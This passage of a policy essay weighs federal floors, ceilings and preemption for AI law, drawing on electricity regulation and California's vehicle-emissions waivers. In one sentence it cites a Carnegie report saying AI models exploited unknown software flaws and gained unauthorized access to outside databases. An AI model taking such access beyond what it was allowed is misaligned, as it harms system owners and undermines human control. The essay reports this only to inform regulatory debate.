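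The mechanism also relies on spillover, since a California law that affected only Californians would not prompt a national company to seek a federal law. Until Congress acts, the complaint that one or two states govern everyone remains valid. *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, in Democracy Journal, defends such spillovers as filling a gap left by Congress, whose members find it safer to leave hard questions to the states than to settle them. A Texan who dislikes the effects of a Californian rule can ask Congress to override it, which is democratic but slow.

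### The floor's advocates in the AI debate

Alvarez wants Congress to prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI and let states go further, with the Clean Air Act as the model. One argument for this approach is that AI changes quickly. In 2025 the House voted to freeze state AI laws for a decade. A decade earlier, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist, so nobody could have written rules for the systems of 2025. The speed of change also counts against a detailed federal floor, because its drafters would be guessing too. A floor of a few prohibitions, which is roughly where Alvarez would begin, is less exposed to this problem.

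Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, objects mainly to the breadth of the proposed preemption. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, argues that lawmakers should regulate complex systems by starting small and adjusting as they learn, and that pausing state laws before writing a replacement does the opposite. He sees no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with the existing laws. He also warns against House child-safety bills that would block any state law that "relates to" their provisions. Almost every rule for technology companies relates to their data or product design, so a narrow federal law could block many state laws.

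Both advocates call the states laboratories. Utah, for example, lets companies test products under relaxed rules, while California has chosen broader duties. These experiments have produced few results so far. Alvarez noted in late 2025 that few state protections had taken effect, and Colorado's 2024 act never did.

Defenders of state law also answer the complaint about a patchwork by pointing out that states coordinate. The Regulatory Review essay cites joint examinations by state bank supervisors and the model statutes of the Uniform Law Commission. Coordination weakens the argument that states serve as laboratories, however, because states that copy one another test only one approach. Ideally, states would try different rules first and then converge on what worked, but California, New York and Illinois aligned their frontier AI laws before anyone could know which rules worked.

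Some Republicans also support state authority. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee co-sponsored a five-year version of the moratorium and then abandoned it, partly out of concern for a Tennessee law that protects artists' voices and likenesses from unauthorized use. Utah extended its law on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, and Texas bans political deepfakes close to elections. When House leaders tried to put a moratorium into the defense bill in late 2025, prominent Republican governors opposed them, according to Butler.

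This coalition is broader than the one for a floor on frontier AI. Most of these Republican laws address particular harms, and the White House would let states enforce general laws that protect children. A legislator in Utah can defend that state's law without wanting California to regulate how OpenAI trains its models. Alvarez also cautions against reading too much into the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, which owed much to poor drafting and the constraints of the budget process.

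### Where Buzbee would accept a ceiling

Buzbee (2008), in *Federal Floors, Ceilings, and the Benefits of Federalism's Institutional Diversity*, agrees with Glicksman and Levy that ceilings are most defensible for mass-produced goods, such as cars and household appliances. A single standard makes sense for these goods if two states demand physically incompatible designs, or if differing rules destroy the savings from large-scale production. Even then, federal law lets California seek permission to set stricter rules. Buzbee sees much less need for uniformity in rules about how companies behave or run their factories, because regulators already tailor such rules to local conditions.

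An AI model resembles a car on this test too. A state law that dictated what a model must refuse to answer would regulate its design, and another state could demand the opposite. California's SB 53 mostly regulates conduct, because a developer can publish a safety framework and report incidents without changing the model. Buzbee's criteria support a federal ceiling much more strongly for the first kind of law than for SB 53. Even with a ceiling, he would want a way for states to seek exceptions, because he thinks a fast-changing risk needs more than one regulator.

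## The case for dividing authority by subject, one step at a time

If a ceiling suits some AI rules and a floor suits others, Congress could write federal rules on one problem at a time and displace only the state laws that deal with the same problem. Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025) and Fu and Phillips-Robins's Carnegie Endowment study *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025) both defend versions of this approach, mainly on historical grounds.

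### How electricity came to have two kinds of regulator

Bullock claims that the United States has always divided authority over important new technologies by subject, one step at a time. States, courts and Congress went back and forth for decades, and Congress displaced particular kinds of state law only after it knew how it wanted to regulate.

Electricity is one of his main examples. American homes began using it in the 1880s, when direct current could travel only a few miles from the generator, so cities did most of the regulating. Alternating current let distant plants serve homes, and states began to take over in 1907. Once power crossed state lines, courts struck down state rules on interstate sales as unconstitutional. Congress responded in 1935 with the Federal Power Act, which put interstate transmission and wholesale sales under a federal commission and left retail sales to the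 states. State and local governments still license electricians and decide how deep companies must bury power lines.

Nobody could have drawn that line in the 1880s, because the interstate market it divides did not yet exist. Bullock writes that if Congress had imposed something like the 2025 AI moratorium on electricity at a similar stage, federal officials would have had to license electricians themselves.

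The history shows more clearly how Americans divided authority than whether they did it well. After a Supreme Court decision in 1927, interstate wholesale sales had no effective regulator for eight years. Bullock lists nuclear power among the technologies that followed the pattern, but it fits poorly. The federal government monopolized the field in 1946 and later gave the states a limited role. Frontier AI could go the same way if officials come to see it mainly as a security matter.

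Bullock makes four suggestions to Congress:

1. Match the scope of preemption to the scope of the federal rule. A federal law that protects AI whistleblowers and makes frontier developers publish safety information could displace state laws on those two subjects, including parts of California's SB 53. It would give no reason to displace state laws on self-driving cars.
2. Displace narrow kinds of state law that legislators already understand.
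3. Leave a subject without any rules only after deciding that it needs none, as Congress did for airline fares and routes in 1978. Most supporters of the moratorium said instead that federal rules would come later.
4. Keep each period of preemption short. Bullock thinks two years might be right and three may be too long. He wrote in November 2025, and three years earlier OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

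The reasons for the last two suggestions, which Buzbee and Hills also gave, are that state rules teach regulators what works and push Congress to write its own. Bullock admits that his approach will let some bad state laws take effect, but he expects them to strengthen the case for preemption, as Colorado's 2024 act did.

### What has moved Congress to act

Fu and Phillips-Robins find three main reasons why Congress has preempted state laws on new technologies: to keep conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to keep a single state from setting rules for the whole country, and to use federal expertise. They also find that Congress has rarely displaced state law without putting a federal rule in its place. Writing the federal rule helps legislators see which state laws to preempt.

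Food labels illustrate the first reason. In the late 1980s many states were considering nutrition labeling bills, and manufacturers asked Congress for a single rule. President George H.W. Bush's administration doubted the need for preemption, while state leaders feared weak federal rules. Legislators then drafted tough rules that states could enforce but not change, and the administration came to support preemption. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the best time for preemption is after state laws begin to conflict but before they become entrenched.

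Vermont illustrates the second reason. In 2014 it became the only state to require labels on genetically modified food without waiting for others to do the same. Its law took effect in July 2016, and within a month President Barack Obama signed a statute that barred such state laws and set a much weaker federal standard. Vogel includes this case in an account of state pressure on Congress, and describes companies accepting stronger federal rules in return for uniformity. The new standard was weaker than Vermont's but stronger than earlier federal law, which had required no such label.

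Fu and Phillips-Robins infer from the Vermont case that acting against a single state is justified only when its rule is out of line with the rest, is flawed in substance, and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. Most experts thought that modified food posed no extra risk and that Vermont's labels would mislead shoppers. The rule could also have spread, since about half the states had similar proposals pending.

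### Whether those reasons now apply to AI

Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025, weeks before California enacted SB 53. They thought state laws on model development could plausibly conflict but had not yet done so, and saw Colorado as the only possible outlier. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws, and Colorado has replaced its AI act.

The new laws have multiplied without much conflict because the three states aligned their main duties, but penalties still differ. A second violation can cost up to $3 million in New York and Illinois, three times California's maximum, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Each law also lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and Illinois extends this to safety frameworks and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States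 Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Congress could therefore achieve some uniformity without preempting anything, although state officials would decide which federal rules qualify.

Illinois is now the closest to an outlier because it is the only one of the three that requires audits. But the main criticism of its audits is that they may be too weak. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and that the statute sets only vague standards and gives no agency explicit power to refine them. He expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. His criticism supports a stronger federal audit, whereas critics of Vermont's rule wanted a weaker one.

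The need for federal expertise has grown most. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking ability alarmed officials who had dismissed such risks. Bullock argues that only the federal government could regulate such systems competently, and that it should start building the capacity now because that takes years. The need for expertise is a stronger argument for adding a federal rule than for removing state ones, as Glicksman and Levy argued about pollution. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn companies hoping for a lenient single regulator that critics accuse the federal agencies for drugs and nuclear power of slowing innovation far more than safety requires.

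On these criteria, the case for a federal frontier rule is stronger than it was in 2025, but the case for displacing the three state laws has changed little. Bullock would still accept replacing the state rules on transparency, incidents and audits with federal rules on the same subjects.

### Where developing a model ends and deploying it begins

Castro would let states regulate how people use AI but not how developers build it, and Fu and Phillips-Robins call this division a natural place to start. Training a model costs a great deal once, and serving each additional customer costs little, while hospitals and landlords use the model in local markets that state officials know. Driverless-car policy has a similar division, with federal rules for the vehicle and state rules for the road.

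The bipartisan House draft of June 2026, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published as *The Great American AI Act* (2026), tries to draw a precise line between developing an AI model and deploying it. For three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development covers what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, training the model, fine-tuning it (adjusting it with further training), and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Deployment begins when the developer makes the model available for others to use, copy or build into software. States could still enforce laws on anything that happens from then on.

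Some laws are easy to classify as regulating either development or use. California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, regulates development. Trahan's office named it as a law the draft would preempt, according to a CQ Roll Call report carried by ArcaMax. Portland, Oregon, restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public, as Hung (2026) describes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*. That ordinance regulates use, so the draft would not preempt it.

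Companion chatbots are a harder case. A Tennessee bill would make it a felony to train an AI system to form an emotional relationship with a person, according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. Suppose a state enacted a milder version that required developers to train companion chatbots not to form such relationships with minors. The draft would preempt this rule because its wording regulates training. The state could then rewrite the rule to bar companies from offering minors a chatbot that forms such relationships. This would protect the same children, but the wording would regulate deployment instead.

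Bullock doubts that courts would look only at a state law's wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on certain meat sales because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses that federal law barred the state from giving. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that a company could realistically obey only by retraining its model would be a law on development. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a newsletter reply to Bullock, answers that the draft covers only AI models, the trained numbers inside a product, not the product built around them. A chatbot company can check ages, filter outputs and direct a distressed user to a crisis line without touching the model, and many such companies do not train models.

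The reply is persuasive for most existing chatbot laws, which regulate whoever offers the service. It is weaker for companies that fine-tune a model they bought, because the House draft treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer of the new version. Much then depends on whether filters and instructions can make a chatbot safe for minors or only retraining can. The answer may differ between companies and change over time.

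Dividing authority by type of harm would avoid some of this. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* would give national security, cybersecurity and weapons risks mainly to Washington, and leave lawsuits and data centers' use of power and water to the states. It accepts that a similar federal law could replace state safety laws such as SB 53. This division makes most subjects easier to assign, but child safety is still hard to place because it is a local concern about a nationally sold product.

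### Ball's trade

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who has since joined OpenAI, proposed an exchange between the two camps. His draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would require companies that spend at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks. It would also require some companies to publish a description of how they intend their language models to behave and how they protect children. This second duty would cover models designed mainly for children, as well as models that minors might use and that have at least 25 million monthly users in the United States.

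In return, for three years, states could not impose new duties in four areas on how developers build, test or release models. They could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI, and apply general law to everyone. The invented examples below show the difference.

| Subject | State rule on developers, barred for three years | State rule on users, still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Build models that refuse to recommend rents | Landlords may not set rents with AI |
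| Discrimination | Test each model for racial bias before release | Employers must review AI hiring decisions |
| Disclosure | Publish each model's known limitations | Clinics must tell patients when AI writes to them |
| Mental health | Train models to discourage compulsive use | Therapists may not leave treatment to a chatbot |

Bullock thinks the proposal strikes roughly the right balance because it names the laws it would displace, though he finds the mental health category too broad. The proposal fits Bullock's first suggestion less well because Ball would add no federal rule on pricing or discrimination. In those areas, states would give up power over developers in exchange for transparency on other subjects. In *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball concedes that it is hard to know what to preempt before deciding what to do. He answers that the technology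 is too new for detailed statutes and that courts can meanwhile apply ordinary negligence law.

### If the next step never comes

This approach assumes that Congress will return to the subject. Bullock himself thought in 2025 that the most likely result of the preemption debate was no federal law at all, because polarization makes piecemeal legislation harder than it was in the twentieth century. The House draft soon met opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). If Congress never passes a first law, the states continue as they do now, and companies don't get the uniformity they want. If it passes one and then stops, that law could last much longer than intended. Bullock fears that the House draft could lock in a framework designed for the models of 2026.

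An expiry date helps because it gives those who would lose from a lapse a reason to press Congress to act. Under Ball's proposal, the bar on state laws would lapse but the transparency duties would be permanent, so companies would want Congress to legislate again. Under the House draft, the federal audits would lapse after three years along with the preemption, so safety advocates would also have something to lose. But temporary preemption can become permanent. Congress passed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access in 1998, kept extending it, and made it permanent in 2016.

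The other difficulty is speed. About half a century passed between the first wired homes and the Federal Power Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report that Phillips-Robins helped write, notes that in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The report adds that acting early may entrench bad policy, while acting late may leave people exposed. Bullock similarly concludes from the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models that when Congress waits, the executive branch improvises with laws written for other purposes.

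Congress could let an agency take some of the steps. The House draft would allow the Commerce Department to write detailed rules and, from 2028, require yearly advice on whether the law's main definitions are out of date. The department could then tighten what developers must publish without a new statute. But the boundary between federal and state authority would stay where Congress had put it until the preemption expired.

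## Car emissions: whether one strict state sets the rule for all

In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new cars but let California ask for permission to set stricter ones. This ceiling with a waiver is still in force, so it offers nearly sixty years of evidence on what happens when one strict state works alongside a national standard.

### How carmakers came to want federal rules

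California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of the smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers fought the limits, lost, and then argued that California was a special case whose rules no other state needed to copy. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that the industry changed its position a few years later, when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits, and asked for national standards. In 1965 Congress gave the executive branch power to write them, and the first federal limits, for 1968 models, largely copied the ones California had applied to 1966 models.

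The 1965 act did not stop states from adding their own standards, so carmakers went back to Congress. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) quotes the House committee's 1967 reasoning that manufacturers needed "clear and consistent answers" about emission controls to keep the savings of large-scale production.

*Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, 1985) attributes the federal laws to the car industry's interests. Lobbying by environmental groups cannot account for them, because those groups had little presence in Washington in the mid-1960s. Carmakers would have preferred no regulation, but once several states were moving to regulate, the realistic choice was between one federal standard and a growing number of state standards, each likely to be stricter than the last.

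The three scholars attribute the much stricter Clean Air Act of 1970 to a different cause, electoral competition. President Richard Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie expected to run against each other in 1972, and each tried to outdo the other on clean air. On this account, pressure from the states explains why carmakers accepted a federal rule, but not why the rule was strict. An industry that asks Congress for preemption may therefore get it while conceding very little, unless somebody in Congress has a separate reason to demand more.

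The carmakers got only partial uniformity in 1967. A House committee had voted to let federal officials decide whether California deserved stricter standards. California's representatives, from both parties, got this reversed on the House floor, requiring officials to grant permission unless they found a reason to refuse. Most later disputes over California's rules have centered on that burden of proof.

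### The ceiling, the waiver and the right to copy

The ceiling is section 209 of the Clean Air Act (*State standards* in the U.S. Code), which forbids states to adopt or enforce "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles." States also may not require an emissions inspection before a new car's first sale. Once the car is registered, states may regulate its use and operation. Ohio, for example, cannot require new cars to be cleaner than the federal standard, but it can test their exhaust every year afterwards.

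The same section provides the waiver. It is open to any state that had adopted emission standards, other than for fumes from the crankcase, before March 30, 1966. The statute does not name California, but no other state qualifies. California first has to determine that its standards, taken "in the aggregate," protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones do. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then holds a public hearing and must grant the waiver unless it makes one of three findings:

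1. California's determination about protectiveness is arbitrary.
2. California does not need the standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions."
3. The standards are inconsistent with section 202(a), the part of the act under which EPA writes its own vehicle standards. That part requires, among other things, that manufacturers get enough time to develop the technology, with consideration of the cost.

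Either side can challenge EPA's decision in court.

Congress added the words "in the aggregate" in 1977. Before then, as the court explained in *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, each California standard had to be at least as strict as its federal counterpart. Suppose the federal limits are 10 units of carbon monoxide and 10 of nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog, and California prefers limits of 12 and 4 because smog is its main problem. It could not have gotten a waiver under the old test, since 12 is looser than 10. Under the new test, it can get one if it reasonably concludes that its standards together protect health at least as well as the federal ones. A car built to California's limits might then exceed the federal limit on carbon monoxide, so Congress also provided that meeting California's standards counts as meeting the federal ones.

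Two rules often cannot be ranked on a single scale. Congress dealt with this by letting the state compare its rules with the federal ones, rather than by defining "stricter" itself. The federal agency could overrule the state only if the comparison was unreasonable. A federal AI statute could do the same for a state rule that gives more privacy but less accountability than the federal rule, though this would require a federal agency willing to defer to the state.

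Section 177, which Congress added in 1977, lets other states join California. Under the U.S. Code's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*, a state with a federally approved plan for cleaning up its air may adopt standards identical to California's if both states adopt them at least two years before the model year begins. In 1990 Congress also barred states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle." So if the federal limit is 10 and California's is 6, New York can choose 10 or 6, but no other limit. Dow (2026), in *Vehicle emissions fight score update*, counts 16 states that have adopted at least some of California's rules, while Mindock (2026), in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*, counts 17.

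California, New York and Illinois have roughly followed this pattern with their frontier AI laws, although no statute required them to. But a strict version of section 177 would have stopped New York from shortening the deadline for incident reports and Illinois from adding audits. Section 177 gives companies certainty by preventing later states from improving on the first state's rules.

Section 209 lets California seek permission to set its own rules for most off-road engines, such as those in lawn mowers. But no state or locality, including California, may set its own standards for new locomotives or for new farm and construction engines under 175 horsepower.

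### How EPA has used its power to refuse

Dow reports that EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers in over five decades. Some go well beyond exhaust limits. Carmakers must repair a car that fails emission standards if the owner has maintained it as instructed, which gives them a reason to write long lists of required maintenance. California restricted those lists, and EPA granted a waiver for the restriction. Manufacturers sued and lost in *Motor & Equip. Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA (I)* (1979), summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter.

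Even a waiver that EPA is willing to grant can take a long time. California requested one for a rule on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks that applied from the 2024 model year. According to EPA's *California State Motor Vehicle and Engine and Nonroad Engine Pollution Control Standards* (2024), the agency announced the request in June 2022 and granted it in December 2024, when the first model year the rule covered was nearly over. A thirty-month delay is a nuisance for cars, which take years to design, but it would be more serious for AI, because developers release several generations of models in that time.

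The serious disputes have been about greenhouse gases and the second ground for refusal, that California does not need its own standards. EPA traditionally asked whether California needed its own emissions program as a whole, and the smog in Los Angeles made that easy to answer. In 2008 and 2019, under Republican presidents, it asked instead whether California needed greenhouse-gas standards. It answered no, reasoning that carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a car emits it, so California's conditions are not unusual. Under Democratic presidents it returned to the older question. In 2022 it concluded that the 2019 action had improperly departed from its practice of considering only the three grounds in the statute.

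Both readings of the test are defensible. The argument for refusing a waiver is essentially the spillover argument that a state should not use an exception meant for local smog to set policy on a global problem. A waiver for state AI rules would face the same objection, because a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would not be specific to one state either. An AI statute that copied the phrase "compelling and extraordinary conditions" would give a hostile administration an easy reason to refuse a waiver.

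### What the standards did to pollution

New American cars emit over 99 percent less air pollution per mile than they did when standards began in 1967. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee, Shapiro and van Benthem, 2023) concludes that exhaust standards caused most of the decline, based on several research designs and half a century of data. The limits tightened at different times for different pollutants and types of vehicle, so the economists could check whether emissions fell when and where the limits did, or might have fallen anyway as engines improved.

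The same economists find that exhaust standards are an expensive way to get clean air. The standards apply only to new vehicles, while older ones produce most of the pollution. In their model, tighter standards would still benefit society, but higher registration fees on dirty vehicles would do more, because owners would scrap them sooner. Section 209 leaves states free to regulate cars already on the road. So the federal ceiling blocks the less effective of the two policies, and states have made little use of registration fees to cut pollution. Part of California's registration fee falls as a car loses value, which makes old cars cheaper to keep.

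These results support exhaust standards in general, most of which were federal, but they don't establish that the waiver helped. Dow credits California's rules with a 98 percent fall in vehicle pollution in the Los Angeles basin over half a century, though new cars became much cleaner in every state. To credit California, one has to show that its rules came first and that the rest of the country followed because of them.

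The evidence that California's rules spread to the whole country is mixed. The 1968 federal limits clearly followed California's. The catalytic converter, which turns pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases, is a weaker example than people often suppose. Congress forced its development with the 1970 act, which required a 90 percent cut in several pollutants within about five years. When EPA gave carmakers more time in 1973, it set tighter interim limits for California so that converters would appear there first. California's limit for 1975 models was 9 grams of carbon monoxide a mile, compared with 15 elsewhere. But carmakers fitted converters to most new cars across the country in 1975. The three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides, is a better example of California's influence. Volvo introduced it there on its 1977 models, and federal limits brought it to the whole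 country around 1981.

California has also made mistakes. In 1990 it ordered large carmakers to make 2 percent of their sales in the state emission-free by 1998, rising to 10 percent in 2003. Batteries weren't good enough, and the state dropped the early targets in 1996. A similar federal mandate would have imposed the error on the whole country. Electric cars did become practical later, so one could also argue that California was merely early. The National Academies committee concluded in 2006 that California had used its authority much as Congress intended, as a laboratory for new technology, and should continue.

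### When makers build one car for everyone

Vogel coined the term "California effect" in the 1990s for the way a large, strict market can raise standards elsewhere. In the simplest version, companies sell the strict product everywhere because it is cheaper to do so. For much of the period after 1970, however, carmakers built separate "California cars" and "49-state cars."

Whether carmakers sell one version of a model or two depends on which costs less. Suppose cleaner equipment costs $100 a car, a model sells 200,000 cars a year, and keeping a second, dirtier version in production costs $6 million a year in engineering, testing and stock.

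| States with the strict rule | Cars that could be the dirtier version | Saved on equipment | Cost of a second version | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California only, 10% of sales | 180,000 | $18 million | $6 million | Two versions |
| California and several others, 50% of sales | 100,000 | $10 million | $6 million | Two versions |
| Most large states, 80% of sales | 40,000 | $4 million | $6 million | One strict version |

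California's standard did not become the national one until other states copied it, which section 177 made easy. In the 1990s several northeastern states moved to adopt California's standards. Carmakers responded by agreeing to sell cleaner cars nationwide, beginning with 1999 models in the Northeast and following in other states two years later. They evidently thought that putting cleaner equipment on every car would cost less than dealing with a growing number of strict states.

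That agreement is some of the better evidence on the cost of having two standards, which economists have studied much less than the pollution. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry came to accept two standards but not more. But its acceptance depended on what the second one required. California's later rules would have ended sales of new cars that run only on gasoline by 2035. Compliance would have depended on what customers wanted to buy as well as what engineers could build. Toyota and General Motors, among others, lobbied Congress for relief.

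When a developer publishes a safety framework to comply with California law, people in every state can read it, so the rule has a national effect even if no other state copies it. Only a state law on the model's design would make the developer compare the cost of a separate version for that state with the cost of changing the model for everyone.

### When a strict state's savings leak away

The early smog limits applied to each car. Federal fuel-economy standards, and later the greenhouse-gas standards, apply to the average of all the cars a company sells in a year, so a strict state can cut its own emissions without changing the national total.

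Suppose a federal standard limits each company's cars to an average of 200 grams of carbon dioxide a mile, and companies build exactly to the limit. States with half of all sales then require an average of 180. The cleaner cars sold there lower each company's national average, so the company can sell dirtier cars elsewhere and still meet the federal standard.

| Federal rule | Strict states | Other states | National average |
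|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 200, no state rule | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Average of 200, strict states require 180 | 180 | 220 | 200 |
| Limit of 200 on every car, strict states require 180 | 180 | 200 | 190 |
| Average of 200 that counts only cars sold in the other states | 180 | 200 | 190 |

Economists call this loss leakage. Under the average in the second row, drivers in the strict states pay for cleaner cars with no benefit to the climate. A limit on every car prevents this because a company gets no credit in Texas for the clean cars it sells in California. Leaving the strict states' cars out of the federal average also prevents it.

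Fourteen states, including California, had pledged to limit greenhouse gases per mile, alongside the national fuel-economy average. In *Unintended Consequences from Nested State and Federal Regulations*, Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2012) simulated the car market over several years and found that 70 to 80 percent of the savings from new cars in those states would be offset by sales in other states and changes in the used-car market. In the example above, a 75 percent loss would mean an average of 215 in the other states and 197.5 nationally. New technology helped less than expected, because an invention that made it cheaper to meet the state limit also gave companies more slack under the federal average.

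The simulation held the federal standard fixed while the states tightened theirs, which is the right way to isolate leakage but leaves out the possibility that state limits will change federal policy. In 2009 the Obama administration, the carmakers and California agreed on a national greenhouse-gas program. EPA issued federal standards in 2010, beginning with 2012 models, and California agreed to treat cars that met them as complying with its own. So the fourteen states' limits may have achieved more by prompting a federal standard than they would have alongside a weak one. Illinois and the other states with frontier AI laws have taken a similar approach by accepting equivalent federal rules.

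None of the AI laws described so far uses an average, so this kind of leakage doesn't affect them. It would if Congress let developers average some measure of risk or testing across all their customers.

### Congress revokes the waivers

The waiver protected California from other states' objections as long as EPA followed its traditional practice. Since 2008, whether California gets or keeps the waiver has depended largely on who was president.

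| Date | What happened to California's greenhouse-gas and vehicle waivers |
|---|---|
| 2008 | EPA refuses a waiver for the first greenhouse-gas standards |
| 2009 | EPA grants it |
| 2013 | EPA grants another, covering later greenhouse-gas and electric-car rules |
| 2019 | EPA withdraws the main parts of the 2013 waiver |
| 2022 | EPA restores them |
| December 2024 | EPA grants waivers for the 2035 gasoline rule and the truck rule on nitrogen oxides |
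| June 2025 | Congress and President Trump revoke both, along with an earlier waiver for electric trucks |
| June 2026 | EPA sends Congress four more waivers for possible repeal |
| September 2026 | A federal judge blocks that step, and the administration appeals |

The 2025 revocations relied on the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule with a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The act also bars the agency from issuing substantially the same rule again unless Congress passes a new law. For decades EPA had classified waivers as orders, which the act doesn't cover. Congress's auditor and the Senate's parliamentarian both advised that the waivers did not qualify, but the Senate passed the resolutions revoking them anyway. California's lawsuit over the revocations is hard to win because the act restricts judicial review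 and the resolutions are now federal law.

The 2026 attempt went worse for the administration because California sued before Congress had voted. The four waivers, which EPA granted between 2009 and 2024, cover cars, trucks and lawn equipment. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary injunction, finding that EPA could not call the waivers rules when it wrote to Congress and then ignore the consequences (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). She also thought the agency's new position could not be reconciled with its earlier statements (Mindock). The administration appealed on September 15, when California's challenge to the 2025 revocations was still pending (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). If the injunction lasts until the Democratic House takes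 office in January 2027, Congress is unlikely to revoke these four waivers.

Whatever the courts decide, the episode has made a waiver look less dependable than it did in 1967. Carmakers planning models for the 2030s cannot know which of California's rules will apply, and neither can the states that copied them. Drafters of an AI waiver could reduce this uncertainty by writing the state's exemption directly into the statute, leaving no agency decision for a later Congress to cancel through a fast-track procedure.

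### A ceiling with no federal standard under it

The Trump administration has also removed the federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, which raises the question of whether the ceiling still applies without them. Section 202(a) requires EPA to regulate a pollutant from new vehicles once it finds that the pollutant endangers public health or welfare. The Supreme Court held in 2007, by 5 votes to 4, that greenhouse gases qualify as air pollutants under the act. EPA made that finding for greenhouse gases in 2009, noting that vehicles covered by the section produced about 23 percent of American greenhouse-gas emissions and 4 percent of the world's in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026).

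EPA withdrew the finding and all the vehicle standards that depended on it on February 12, 2026. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) describes EPA's reasons. EPA now reads section 202(a) as covering only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure. It also argues that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter, that regulating them would be costly and futile, and that Congress would have had to grant such a power more clearly. Kranz and colleagues think much of this repeats arguments that the Supreme Court rejected in 2007. Massachusetts, California and others challenged the repeal in March, and the case was still pending on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

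If the repeal survives, one reading of the law, which EPA holds, is that the ceiling on state standards "continues to apply by its own force," in the rule's words as quoted in JD Supra's *EPA Repeals Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards and the Underlying Endangerment Finding*. The wording of section 209 gives this some support, because it bars any state standard on emissions from vehicles that are subject to federal regulation, and cars remain subject to federal limits on other pollutants. *EPA's proposed Endangerment Finding rescission* (Engels, Kranz and Mergen, 2025) points out that EPA also argued, when it proposed the repeal, that it might still regulate some greenhouse gases for their local effects. On this reading, neither the federal government nor the states would limit carbon dioxide from new cars, unless California gets a waiver. The result would resemble a moratorium without a federal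 rule, except that it would not expire.

The states' best reply is that if section 202(a) doesn't cover greenhouse gases, a state standard for them is outside the federal scheme and the ceiling doesn't reach it. The environmental law blog Legal Planet described the effect of a repeal on state power over tailpipe emissions as unclear but possibly positive. If this argument won, California would no longer need a waiver for greenhouse-gas standards. The ban on a third vehicle might also stop applying, since it limits what states may do under section 177 and they would no longer be relying on that section. Any state could then write its own standard, the situation that sent carmakers to Congress in the 1960s.

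EPA knew of this risk. A lawyer quoted in E&E News' *EPA endangerment repeal could expose industry to legal blowback* said the agency's first priority was to get rid of the finding, its second was to make the repeal last, and its third was to preserve preemption. The government has also argued, in lawsuits against climate laws in New York and Vermont, that the Clean Air Act's comprehensive program for greenhouse gases displaces state law. New York's attorney general called that argument inconsistent with the repeal, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Endangerment Finding Aftermath*.

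The states would still face a second federal statute, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which bars state laws "related to" fuel-economy standards. A limit on carbon dioxide per mile is very nearly a limit on fuel per mile, and the Justice Department has sued California on this ground. A federal court in Vermont rejected the argument in 2007, but largely because an EPA waiver gave a state standard federal status of its own. A state standard without a waiver would not have that defense.

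If a state did overcome both obstacles, leakage would mostly stop. EPA has removed its limit on carmakers' average greenhouse-gas emissions, and in 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing the fuel-economy average to zero, so carmakers no longer need clean cars in California to offset dirtier ones in Texas. Each strict state would keep nearly all the savings its drivers paid for, but cars sold in other states would face no effective federal limit.

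The repeal also weakens the argument that a single federal rule lets companies plan. Every administration since 2009 has rewritten the greenhouse-gas standards for cars. The Congressional Research Service notes that EPA estimated net benefits from the rules it issued in 2024 and then, in three of four scenarios, from abolishing them in 2026. The 2026 analysis left out the health effects of other pollutants. Carmakers now have no EPA greenhouse-gas standard to meet, and no assurance that the next administration won't bring one back.

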